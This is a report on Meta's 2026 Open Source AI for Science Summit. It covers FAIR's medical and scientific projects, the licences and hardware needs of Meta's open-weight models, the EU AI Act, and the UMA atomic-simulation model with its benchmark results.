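# Meta's Open Source AI for Science Summit, October 2026

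## The two-day summit and what is on record about it

Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), Meta's long-term research group, hosted the two-day Open Source AI for Science Summit in Menlo Park, California, in October 2026. Researchers from universities, hospitals and industry came to discuss how scientists use AI models that outsiders can download and run themselves. The meeting covered healthcare, neuroscience, chemistry, materials science and mathematics.

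Meta supplied that outline and nearly everything else on record. In November the company published a highlights post on its research blog and a news release about three medical projects. It appears that no journalist reported from the summit and no participant has written about it publicly. The summit's host and subject are therefore fairly clear, but what people said there is much less clear.

### FAIR, the host

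FAIR's senior director, Kristin Lauter, gave a University of Texas audience a short history of the group in May 2025. *Enabling Scientific Breakthroughs with Open Source AI Releases* (Lauter, 2025) dates the group's founding to 2013 and lists laboratories in Menlo Park, Seattle, New York, Montreal, Pittsburgh, Paris and London. In 2016 the group introduced PyTorch, a free software library that many AI researchers now use to build and train neural networks. Lauter's list of later releases includes Segment Anything (SAM), which outlines objects in pictures; DINO, which learns to recognise visual features without human labels; and the Llama language models.

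The scientific work developed alongside these. FAIR published a series of chemistry datasets, starting with catalysts and extending to ordinary molecules in 2025, and a Paris-linked team under Jean-Rémi King compared AI models with recordings of the brain. Lauter distinguishes FAIR's own work from what others did with its models. For instance, FAIR used DINO in its work on X-ray analysis with the Paris public hospitals and on estimating forest canopy height. Outside groups applied the same model to fetal heart screening, endoscopy and the study of tissue samples.

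FAIR's place in the company has changed since that talk. According to labindex's *Meta*, an entry in an online directory of AI laboratories, the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded the group. In June 2025 Meta combined it with its foundation-model and applied-research teams in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and LeCun left in November 2025 to start a company. On its research pages, Meta describes FAIR's aim as "advanced machine intelligence" that will help its future products. That description does not mention science, the subject of the summit.

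### What a hospital can do with an open model

Readers need to know the terms "foundation model", "open-weight model" and "fine-tuning" to follow this work, and one example can explain all three. Suppose a hospital wants software to pick out radiology exams that a second doctor should check.

Hospitals have far too little data and computing power to train a model from scratch, so they start from a *foundation model*, a large model already trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. A language model of this kind can already read a radiology report, but it hasn't been trained to judge which reports need a second look.

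If the model is *open-weight*, its maker has published the parameters, or weights. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine the model's output for a given input. The hospital copies them onto its own computers and runs the model there.

The next step is *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The hospital might collect several thousand old reports, mark the ones where a second reading changed the diagnosis, and continue training the model on them. Each round adjusts the weights slightly, until the model's output agrees more often with the marks. Staff then test the model on reports held back from training, since a good score on reports it was trained on would prove little.

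The patient records can stay inside the hospital throughout. With a closed model, the hospital would usually have to send its text to the vendor's servers, and it could adapt the model only in ways the vendor allowed. The vendor could also change or retire the model during a study.

In *Enabling AI for Medicine with Open Source AI Models*, a talk to the French medical research institute INSERM, Lauter (2025) describes a similar product, Guardian, from Zauron Labs. Guardian is a fine-tuned version of Llama that runs locally and identifies radiology exams likely to benefit from a second review. Lauter gives no accuracy figure for it. Lauter also describes AIChat, a secure platform on which students and staff at the University of Texas in Houston use Llama for research. Image models can be adapted too. MedSAM is a version of Segment Anything adapted to medical images, and according to Lauter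 it covers ten types of imaging and more than 30 types of cancer.

The size of the model a hospital can run depends on its equipment. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published on 15 October, the month of the summit, describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Meta advertises that it can run on Apple's most powerful desktop computers. The company had already released other open-weight models in August, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models...*

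"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". Strictly, it requires releasing the code and enough information about the training data for others to study and change the model, as well as the weights. Meta uses "open source" more loosely. The summit had "Open Source" in its name, but the news release that followed has "Open-Weight" in its title, and Meta (2026) filed a July post on its models at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory under "Open Source".

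### What Meta published afterwards

The fuller public account is a news release. In *Researchers Are Using Meta's Open-Weight AI Models to Transform Medicine*, Meta describes three projects, says that it interviewed the researchers at the summit, and links to the highlights post for more about the event. The researchers are:

- Peter DeBlieux of Louisiana State University, whose team is building a virtual-reality coach for medical procedures;
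- Pierre Bourdillon of the Rothschild Hospital Foundation in Paris, who wants to simulate seizures in order to work out where a patient's epilepsy begins;
- Wolfgang Pernice of Columbia University, who studies how rare diseases look in microscope images of cells.

These are the only participants from outside Meta whom the release identifies. According to the release, they were interviewed at the summit, but Meta does not state that any of them gave a talk or a demonstration. Meta also reports no results. It calls all of the work "early-stage" and mostly describes what it might do in the future. For example, DeBlieux's system "will aim to provide" guidance, and Bourdillon's approach "could one day" help doctors form a hypothesis.

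All three projects are in medicine or brain research. The release contains no names, models or findings from the meeting in chemistry, materials science or mathematics. Meta has published a good deal in chemistry and materials science, but that does not show that any of this work was part of the summit's programme.

It also matters that Meta selected the three cases from among its own partners. Pernice worked with Meta on adapting the DINO models, and Bourdillon's hospital had already carried out a joint study with the company on how the brain comes to represent language, which appears in Meta's *Sharing new breakthroughs and artifacts supporting molecular property prediction, language processing* (2025). Meta writes that the researchers are adapting its models "independently", and also that their projects benefit from a partnership that brings funding and access to models. Both can be true,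 since a university team can run its own study on a company's grant.

Louisiana State has a more recent tie to Meta. In the October 2026 release *Meta Partners With Five US Universities to Accelerate Medical and Scientific Breakthroughs*, Meta announced $2 million in grants to Louisiana State, Caltech, Ohio State's medical college, Indiana University and UTHealth Houston. The money supports research with Meta's models in medicine, physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and mathematics. Examples include a camera system that watches for dislodged breathing tubes in infants and a project to estimate the risk of a common form of heart failure from routine scans. Meta does not mention the summit in the release or list DeBlieux's project among the examples. It is unknown whether the other grant holders went to Menlo Park.

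There was little press interest. The only coverage of the November release found so far is a brief from the Chinese financial newswire 财联社, *研究人员正利用Meta的开放权重AI模型推动医学变革* (2026), whose headline translates Meta's own. The brief appeared on 24 November, so the release was out by then. It repeats Meta's points about medical training, epilepsy and rare diseases.

The release does not give the summit's exact dates in October. No programme, attendee list, recording or slides have come to light outside Meta's own pages. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much time each field received, whether speakers presented unpublished results, or whether anyone raised objections. Scientific conferences normally publish abstracts or proceedings, which let outsiders check claims against the work. To check claims from this summit, readers have to consult the papers that the researchers and FAIR have published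 separately.

### The earlier meeting in Austin

Meta had held a similar event before, in Austin, Texas. The account of it is Chan's *Open Science Community Harnessing the Power of Open-Source AI*, a post on the website of the AI Alliance. IBM and Meta launched the Alliance in 2023 to promote open AI, so this account is not independent either. Chan calls the event Meta's "inaugural Open Source AI Summit for Advancing Scientific Discovery" and describes discussions, workshops and demonstrations for scientists and academics.

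In the undated post, Chan writes only that the summit took place "recently", but also discusses Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a large collection of quantum-chemistry calculations that Meta released on 14 May 2025. Chan writes that the dataset took 6 billion "compute hours", while Meta's announcement gives the figure in "core hours". Semafor's *Meta releases chemistry data promising to supercharge scientific research*, published on the day of the release, also uses the unusual phrase "compute hours", in an almost identical sentence. Chan therefore wrote the post on or after 14 May 2025, and the Austin summit most likely took place around the middle of that year, though the exact day is unknown. The only links between the summit and the University of Texas symposium on AI in healthcare, where Lauter spoke in May 2025, are the state, the period and some of the same examples, though the two events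 are easy to confuse.

Chan illustrates the value of open models with work by several researchers:

- Xiaoqian Jiang and colleagues at the University of Texas in Houston, who use Meta's models across the medical system there;
- Bo Wang, who developed MedSAM and its successor to find possible cancer in lymph nodes;
- Wei Liu of the Mayo Clinic, who built RadOnc-GPT on Llama to help plan radiation treatment;
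- Sam Blau of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who worked with Meta on OMol25.

Chan does not say that any of them spoke in Austin, or even attended. Neither meeting has a public speaker list, so the speakers cannot be compared. None of these names appears in Meta's release about the 2026 summit, though Jiang's institution is among the recipients of the October grants.

The subjects can be compared only roughly. Medicine is prominent in both accounts, and chemistry and materials appear both in Chan's post and among the five fields of 2026. Neuroscience and mathematics are missing from Chan's examples, but FAIR was already publishing brain research at the time, so their absence may reflect Chan's selection more than the programme. The change in models is clearer. Llama appears throughout the Austin post, including in the Houston chat platform and the Mayo Clinic's planning tool. Meta's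 November 2026 release does not mention Llama and names newer models: Muse Glimmer, SAM 3, DINOv3 and Brain2Qwertyv2, the last of which comes from FAIR's research on decoding brain activity.

### Kinds of evidence in the five fields

The case for Meta's models in science has to rest on published work, which varies greatly in what it can establish.

In chemistry and materials science, most of the evidence consists of simulations and benchmark tests. Density functional theory (DFT) is a standard but slow way to compute the energies of atoms, and the forces on them, from quantum mechanics. Researchers train a faster model on DFT results, then compare its predictions with DFT results that were not in its training data. Lauter says one such model, UMA, is 10,000 times faster than DFT. A good score means that the model can stand in for DFT while using less computation. Laboratory work is still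 needed to find out whether a chemist can make a compound and whether it behaves as DFT predicts.

In some neuroscience experiments, researchers record brain activity while volunteers read, listen or type, and test how much of the text or sound a model can recover from the signal. These experiments usually involve a small number of people under laboratory conditions. A method that works on a healthy volunteer sitting still in a scanner may fail for a patient who has lost the ability to speak.

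Image models are easier to score because researchers can compare their outlines or labels with an expert's. The score applies to the test images and can be lower with a different microscope, scanner or group of patients.

The projects in hospitals and medical schools are at a much earlier stage. A prototype can show that a tool is feasible and that doctors are willing to try it. Finding out whether patients or students do better with the tool requires comparing them with a group that doesn't use it.

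Mathematics is the exception, since a correct proof needs no sample or trial. Once people or a proof-checking program have verified every step, the theorem stands regardless of who or what wrote the proof. The remaining questions are how much the theorem matters and how much of the work the mathematicians did themselves.

Lauter counts a billion downloads of Llama and 2.4 million of DINOv2. These figures measure reach, but a laboratory can download a model many times, or try it once and never use it again.

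## Which Meta models are open, and on what terms

A company may build a product on Muse Glimmer, a small language model, without asking Meta for permission. Meta released the brain model TRIBE v2 for non-commercial use only. *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes Muse Wonder as Meta's most capable model. Meta offers it through an online service, but nobody outside the company can download it.

### What "open" can cover

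A laboratory can run and fine-tune a model with the weights alone. The training code shows how the developer built the model and lets others repeat the process on new data. The training data, or a good description of it, lets scientists check whether test examples were in the training set. Legal permission is separate from access, so a file that anyone can download may still come with a licence that forbids selling a product built on it.

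The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation that has maintained the standard definition of open source software since 1998, published a definition for AI in October 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms practical, the developer has to release three things:

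- the parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The developer doesn't have to release the data itself. A hospital that trained a model on patient records could keep the records private, as long as it described where they came from and how it selected and processed them. It would also have to list any training data that others can download or buy. Some free-software advocates objected because nobody can fully reproduce a model without its data.

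### From closed to open in six months

Meta became known for open models with Llama, whose weights it first released in 2023. In April 2026 it moved away from open releases with Muse Spark, which was its first AI model in a year, according to *Life After Llama*. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that the model would be proprietary, although Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the Muse family would include "new open source models".

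Many developers were unhappy with the decision. In July the software engineer Addy Osmani described the reaction as a sense of loss, because Meta was the lab that had made open weights mainstream. He had some sympathy for the company, since anyone releasing a leading model faces competitive, safety and regulatory pressures, but he hoped it would reconsider.

On 10 August Meta released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer and promised to open the much larger Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favour of open AI the same day. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish the model's weights but still planned to publish those of version 1.2.

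Meta kept that promise on 15 October by releasing Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. It accepts text, images, audio and video, produces text, and can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once. Meta started from version 1.2 and gave it further safety training, because people who download a model run it without the filters Meta uses on its own services. According to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's PyTorch team, the model has the same base as version 1.3. Version 1.3 itself is not available to download.

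Three days earlier, Meta had launched a better model, Muse Wonder, without releasing its weights. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that for reasons of security and performance, the company generally does not open its most advanced technology. If Meta keeps to that policy, researchers who need to run a model themselves can expect one less advanced than Meta's best.

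### The licences

Muse Glimmer has the simplest terms. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard software licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. The licence allows commercial use in any field, as long as anyone who redistributes the model keeps the licence and copyright notices. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the licence as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

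Meta released Muse Spark Open under a new Muse Model License, which it describes as having "limited commercial terms". *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) lists the main ones. Developers can adapt the model or include it in their own software for free. A company that sells access to it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Products must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and the license prohibits military and critical-infrastructure uses. According to the software company Mixpeek, users must also accept conditions before they can download the weights from Hugging Face, the website where most developers get models.

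These terms look generous for a university group. It is less clear how the ban on critical infrastructure applies to hospitals, because the US government counts healthcare among its critical-infrastructure sectors. Riley mentions no rule on medical use. A hospital that wanted to use the model to help run its wards, rather than to analyse old records for a study, would need a lawyer to check how the licence defines critical infrastructure.

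The table sets these two models beside the specialised ones that appear in Meta's scientific work.

| Model | What Meta released | Licence | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open (text, images, audio, video) | Weights; code for running and fine-tuning | Muse Model License | Separate agreement for larger hosting companies; no military or critical-infrastructure use |
| Muse Glimmer (text, images) | Weights; code for running | Apache 2.0 | None on commercial or medical use |
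| SAM 3 (outlines objects) | Weights; code for running and fine-tuning; test data | SAM License | Commercial use allowed; no military, weapons or nuclear use |
| DINOv3 (image features) | Weights; training code | DINOv3 License | Commercial use allowed; no military, weapons or nuclear use |
| UMA (atoms and molecules) | Weights, on request; code; most of the training data | FAIR Chemistry License for the weights | Commercial use allowed within an acceptable-use policy |
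| Brain2Qwerty v2 (decodes typing from brain signals) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| TRIBE v2 (predicts brain responses) | Weights; code | Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0 | Non-commercial use only |

The entries for the specialised models are less certain than those for the two Muse models because they give the terms at first release, which Meta may have changed since. A laboratory should read the licence file that comes with its download. A company that sells diagnostic software also has to satisfy medical regulators, whatever the underlying model's licence allows.

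None of the models with confirmed terms clearly meets the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires permission to use a model "for any purpose". Muse Spark Open does not meet it because its licence excludes whole fields of use. The restrictions on SAM 3, DINOv3, UMA and TRIBE v2 disqualify them for the same reason. Muse Glimmer's licence gives the required permission, but the model probably fails the definition's data requirement. Meta made it by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. To build an equivalent, an outsider would need a detailed account of the inputs Meta gave the larger model and how it selected the answers.

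FAIR has published most of the calculations used to train UMA, so chemists can examine them and train a competing model, but FAIR restricts how they may use UMA's weights. UMA is arguably more open than Glimmer for a scientist who wants to check a result, though a start-up that wants to sell a product would prefer Glimmer's terms.

Meta itself blurs these differences. The PyTorch team writes that Muse Spark Open is available under the Muse Model License and, a paragraph later, calls it "a top open source choice for safety". Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* puts "open source" in quotation marks even though Muse Glimmer has the freest licence of the models. The argument goes back to 2023, when the Open Source Initiative objected to Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source. Llama 2's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly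 users to ask Meta for permission.

### The exemption in European law

The label has legal consequences in the European Union. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 releases developers from both duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. As Constantin points out, the exemption doesn't apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

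The subheading on Kitson's article said that Muse Spark Open would "take advantage of exemptions" in the Act. That looks doubtful because, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't count as free and open source if it requires some commercial users to obtain a separate licence, and the $20 million rule appears to do that.

The model may also be too large. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. With 42 billion active parameters, Muse Spark Open would cross the line after roughly 40 trillion tokens:

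6 × (42 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25

Other developers have trained large models on about that much text. Meta's release post gives no figure for training data or computation, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Muse Glimmer is more likely to qualify for the exemption because it is smaller and has an Apache licence.

These duties fall on Meta, not on a European laboratory that downloads a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand radiology reports uses far less than that. Laboratories do face an indirect risk. Kitson notes that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and that Meta has refused to sign the EU's code of practice, so the company might one day decide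 that releasing a model in Europe isn't worth the trouble.

### What it takes to run Muse Spark Open

A licence to use Muse Spark Open is of little use to a laboratory without enough memory to load it. The model is a *mixture of experts*, which means that most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. Each of these layers uses 8 of its 256 experts at a time (Fernandez, *Muse Spark Open*, 2026). This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because all 256 must stay loaded in case the next token needs a different eight.

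Memory is therefore the main obstacle. In the 16-bit BF16 format, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights alone fill about 1.6 terabytes. Fernandez reports that Meta recommends at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory for this version, and that Hugging Face tested it on 32 Nvidia H200 processors. Meta also supplies a version compressed to about four bits per parameter. It needs at least 700 gigabytes, and Hugging Face ran it on eight B200 processors. This compression makes the weights less precise and can reduce output quality, so a group publishing results should say which version it used.

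Few individual laboratories own either kind of machine, though many universities can get time on one through a shared computing centre. As an alternative, Meta advertises a pair of Apple's Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. A pair costs at least $10,998 before tax, but Fernandez notes that this price covers only the basic amount of memory. As of 21 October, Apple had not announced the price of the 512-gigabyte option or delivered the machines.

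Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reports just over 36 tokens per second on four Mac Studios with 8,192 tokens of context, which is faster than most people read but slow for large jobs. At that speed, writing 500-token summaries of 10,000 radiology reports, one at a time, would take a hospital about 39 hours, plus the time to process the reports themselves. Longer inputs take up more memory, so a laboratory may not be able to use the full million tokens of context on desktop machines.

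Renting is far cheaper. Fernandez found three hosting companies charging $1.25 per million tokens of input and $4.25 per million tokens of output. If each report is 1,000 tokens long, the whole job costs about $34. But the text then leaves the hospital, which removes one of the main reasons for choosing an open-weight model. Renting keeps another advantage, since a group can move to a different host, or later to its own machines, and continue with the same model.

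Fine-tuning the model is even harder. PyTorch's free training software supports it, but adjusting every weight by the usual method takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 13 terabytes for this model. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones, but the computers still have to hold the whole model.

Most university groups would do better to start with Muse Glimmer. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) says that the full-precision version runs on one H100, a processor common in research clusters. A compressed version takes 18 gigabytes, plus 5 for a helper model that speeds it up, and fits on an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. By the same 16-byte rule, fine-tuning all of Glimmer takes roughly 480 gigabytes, which fits on a single large server. Hugging Face (2026) lists document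 analysis among the private, local uses the model suits. Each group has to test on its own data whether the model is accurate enough for a given medical or scientific task.

### Why Meta changed course, and what critics said

Zuckerberg's stated reason for the open-source approach is to distribute power. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) describes his August essay, in which he warned against a few people, companies or governments controlling superintelligence. He argued that most other laboratories build AI for institutions, and that their lead would favour institutions over individuals.

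Competition with China is the other main theme. Nolan reports that Zuckerberg presented Meta's open models as an answer to models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. Zuckerberg opposed restricting access to foreign open models and asked the US government to remove obstacles for American ones instead. One of these obstacles concerns distillation, which US officials want to stop Chinese companies from using on American models. Zuckerberg defended the practice, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta has an interest in distillation because it used the technique to make Glimmer, though from one of its own models.

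Chinese models still outperform Meta's in some areas, according to Meta's own figures. Riley reports that Kimi K3 scored 85 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 76.4 for Muse Spark Open, and that two other Chinese models also scored higher than Meta's. Muse Spark Open came first on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can choose the right software tools for a task. Neither test measures scientific ability. A laboratory that is free to use Chinese models has no obvious reason to prefer Meta's before comparing them on its own work.

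Nolan also suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Openness also sets Meta apart from its rivals and gives it an argument for government support. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests that Zuckerberg wrote the essay mainly to join other AI executives who publish long reflections on humanity's future. It finds Glimmer itself much more interesting, because many organisations want to run models locally and keep control of their data.

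The most serious criticism is that Meta is inconsistent. Kitson contrasts its decision to keep Muse Wonder closed with Zuckerberg's suggestion in a podcast interview that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Wang's security concerns may be a good reason to hold Wonder back, but OpenAI and Anthropic can give the same reason.

### FAIR's position inside Meta

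Meta credits both Muse models, Muse Spark Open and Glimmer, to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division under Wang that includes FAIR, rather than to the group that hosted the summit.

Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, had left shortly before Meta formed the division. Rob Fergus, who had helped start FAIR a decade earlier, returned from Google DeepMind to run it. In August 2025 Meta split the division into four groups: a small team to build its largest models, FAIR, a product group and an infrastructure group. Wang told staff that FAIR would supply ideas for the large models. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs across the division, including some at FAIR, but spared the team building the largest models. In November FAIR's founder, Yann LeCun, announced plans to leave at the end of the year.

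FAIR has nevertheless continued to publish, and its scientific models probably face less commercial pressure than Muse does. Meta doesn't sell chemistry software or brain scanners, so it gives up little revenue by releasing UMA or TRIBE v2. Muse Spark, by contrast, powers Meta's assistant and coding tools, and the company has changed its mind twice in a year about opening it. A laboratory that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using that version under its licence, but it has no assurance that Meta will release the next one.

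## Simulations and benchmark tests in chemistry and materials science

FAIR's main model for chemistry and materials science is the Universal Model for Atoms (UMA), which predicts the forces between atoms. It is a substitute for density functional theory (DFT), which is so slow that chemists rarely use it on more than a few hundred atoms. UMA's predictions match DFT's most closely for ordinary organic molecules and less closely for molecules with unusual charges or unpaired electrons.

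### How a model replaces DFT

A DFT program starts from the element and position of each atom. It calculates how the electrons are distributed around the nuclei, and from that the energy of the whole structure. The computing time rises roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so a molecule with twice as many atoms takes about eight times as long.

A machine-learned interatomic potential starts from the same list of atoms but skips the electrons. It is a neural network that has learned from a large number of finished DFT calculations. In UMA's case, the steps are:

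1. The user enters the element and position of each atom, the total charge, and the spin, which depends on the number of unpaired electrons.
2. The network assigns each atom a list of numbers based on its element.
3. It updates each atom's numbers using those of its neighbours within 6 ångströms (Å), about the length of four carbon–carbon bonds, and repeats this several times.
4. From the final numbers, it predicts E, the energy of the whole structure.
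5. It calculates the force on each atom from the way E would change if that atom moved slightly.

In mathematical terms, the force on atom i is the negative gradient of the energy with respect to the atom's position, rᵢ:

Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ

The minus sign means that the force points towards lower energy. Stretching a hydrogen molecule, for example, raises its energy, so the force pulls the two atoms back together.

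In a molecular dynamics simulation, a program uses the forces to calculate where every atom will be one femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later. It moves the atoms there, runs the model again to get new forces, and repeats. Chemists can also use the forces to move the atoms toward lower energy until they settle into a stable shape.

During training, the developers compare the model's predictions with DFT and adjust its weights to reduce the difference, called the loss. In simplified form, for a structure of N atoms, the loss is:

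L = λ_E · |E − E_DFT| / N + λ_F · (1/N) · Σᵢ |Fᵢ − Fᵢ,DFT|

The weights λ_E and λ_F set how much errors in energy and force count. Forces are especially useful because a 50-atom molecule provides one energy value but 150 force values, three for each atom.

In *UMA*, Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) describe training the small and medium versions in two stages. They first used a separate output to predict the forces directly, which is faster, with energy and force weights of 10 and 30. They then removed that output, calculated the forces from the energy as above, and changed the weights to 20 and 2. The second stage matters for long simulations because the simulated atoms can slowly gain or lose energy for no physical reason if a model's forces don't match its energy.

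### Open Molecules 2025 and the earlier datasets

Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) supplies most of UMA's training data on molecules. Berkeley Lab and Meta led the project, and six universities took part. The first release had over 100 million DFT calculations. The updated version of *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) reports totals of more than 140 million calculations and 6.6 billion core-hours, or about 47 core-hours per calculation. Meta ran nearly all of the calculations on its own servers when they would otherwise have been idle.

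OMol25 uses a computationally demanding version of DFT. Its *functional*, the formula that approximates how the electrons affect one another's energy, is ωB97M-V. Its *basis set*, the mathematical functions that describe where the electrons can be, is def2-TZVPD. According to Levine and colleagues, the only functionals that consistently outperform ωB97M-V require far too much computation to run at this scale.

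The dataset covers 83 elements and four broad kinds of molecule:

- biomolecules, such as pieces of protein, DNA and RNA, often with a drug-like molecule sitting in a protein's binding pocket;
- metal complexes, in which other molecules surround a metal atom, as in many catalysts;
- electrolytes, the mixtures of charged particles and solvent found in batteries;
- other small molecules, including many that the team recalculated from older public datasets.

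The structures have 50 atoms on average and 350 at most. Meta says simulations in earlier molecular datasets included only 20 to 30. Many structures are deliberately unstable. To cover chemical reactions, the team pushed some atoms together and pulled others apart until bonds formed or broke, then ran DFT on snapshots along the way. The dataset leaves out the radioactive elements heavier than bismuth. It also had no polymers, but Meta's *FAIR Chemistry Papers* lists a separate dataset, Open Polymers 2026, that covers them.

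FAIR had already built similar datasets for other areas of the field. Open Catalyst 2020 (OC20) has more than a million combinations of a solid surface and a molecule stuck to it, because many industrial reactions happen on the surface of a catalyst. Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) covers inorganic solids. Another dataset covers crystals made of organic molecules, and a fourth covers metal-organic frameworks, which are porous solids that might capture carbon dioxide from air. FAIR trained UMA on all of these datasets and OMol25.

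| Dataset | Subject | Structures used to train UMA (millions) | Average atoms per structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC20, extended | Molecules on catalyst surfaces | 229 | 77 |
| OMat24 | Inorganic materials | 101 | 19 |
| OMol25, early portion | Molecules | 76 | 52 |
| ODAC25 | Metal-organic frameworks | 29 | 178 |
| OMC25 | Molecular crystals | 25 | 130 |

The total is about 459 million structures containing over 30 billion atoms, and half the structures concern catalysts. The count for OMol25 is lower than in the full dataset because the calculations were still running when training began. FAIR used all of OMol25 for the versions it released.

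### One model for molecules, crystals and catalysts

These datasets are inconsistent with one another. FAIR calculated OMat24 with PBE, a functional that requires less computation and is common in materials science, and OC20 with a variant of PBE. The same atoms in the same positions therefore have a different "correct" energy in each dataset, and a model trained on all five without labels identifying the dataset would have to average the energies.

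UMA avoids this by taking an extra input, a label for the dataset whose DFT settings it should imitate. A chemist studying a drug molecule selects OMol25, and a physicist studying an alloy selects OMat24. The rest of the network is the same for both, so it can apply what it learned from one dataset to the other, such as from oxygen in crystals to oxygen in molecules.

One network has to be large to hold that much chemistry, and large networks are slow. FAIR's solution is a *mixture of linear experts*. At certain points the network has several sets of weights, W₁, W₂ and so on, instead of one. It multiplies its input x by a blend of them:

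y = Σₖ αₖWₖx = W\*x

The proportions αₖ depend on which elements are present, the charge, the spin and the chosen dataset, but not on where the atoms are. The atoms move during a simulation, but these inputs stay the same, so the program can calculate the blend W\* once, at the start, and discard the separate experts. Muse Spark Open can't do this because it picks new experts for every token.

The medium version, UMA-M, has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for a given structure. The small version, UMA-S, uses about 6 million of its 150 million. In Wood and colleagues' tests, a small model without experts did worse when trained on all the datasets than when trained on just one. With experts, the model trained on all the datasets roughly matched the single-dataset models. In March 2026 FAIR updated the small version to UMA-S-1.2, which has twice as many experts, more training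 data and a new way of handling charge.

### What a nanosecond costs

A simple calculation shows why speed matters so much. Suppose a chemist wants to watch a molecule for one nanosecond, a billionth of a second, in steps of one femtosecond. That takes a million steps, and each step needs a new set of forces. If DFT takes an hour per step:

1,000,000 × 1 hour = 1,000,000 hours ≈ 114 years

With the 10,000-fold speed-up that Meta claims for UMA:

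1,000,000 hours ÷ 10,000 = 100 hours ≈ 4 days

The hour is only an assumption, and UMA's speed advantage increases with the size of the structure, because DFT's computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms while UMA's grows in proportion to it. The speeds that Wood and colleagues measured are a better guide. UMA-M runs 3 steps per second and UMA-S-1.2 runs 24 for 1,000 atoms on one Nvidia H100 processor. Simulating a nanosecond would take nearly four days with the medium model and about half a day with the small one.

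Simulating the folding of many proteins, which takes microseconds or longer, would require at least a thousand times more steps than simulating a nanosecond. Chemists may benefit more from using the speed to screen molecules. In Semafor's *Meta releases new data set, AI model*, Larry Zitnick of FAIR suggested running thousands of candidate molecules at once instead of waiting days for each.

Simulations can also break down before they finish, for example when a small error in the forces sends atoms flying apart. *UniFFBench* (2025), a set of tests for models of this kind, found only a fourfold difference in raw speed, from 0.7 to 2.8 seconds per step on its test systems. The practical difference was more than 53-fold after accounting for failed simulations.

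### How closely UMA matches DFT

Chemists often aim for an error below 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), which they call chemical accuracy. This threshold equals about 43 millielectronvolts (meV) per molecule. The target is strict because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of ten.

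Wood and colleagues tested UMA on structures they had kept out of training. The table gives the average difference from DFT and the error they consider low enough to be useful in practice.

| Test | UMA-S-1.2 | UMA-M-1.1 | Useful level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inorganic crystals (meV per atom) | 17.4 | 18.2 | 10–20 |
| Alloys of up to six metals (meV per atom) | 17.2 | 21.9 | 10–20 |
| New molecules on new catalyst surfaces (meV) | 64.5 | 45.5 | 100 |
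| Molecules with new chemical formulas (meV) | 44.2 | 59.9 | 43 |
| Proteins containing metals (meV) | 78.9 | 55.0 | 43 |
| Molecular crystals (meV per atom) | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1–3 |
| Gases in metal-organic frameworks (meV) | 302.5 | 294.1 | 100 |

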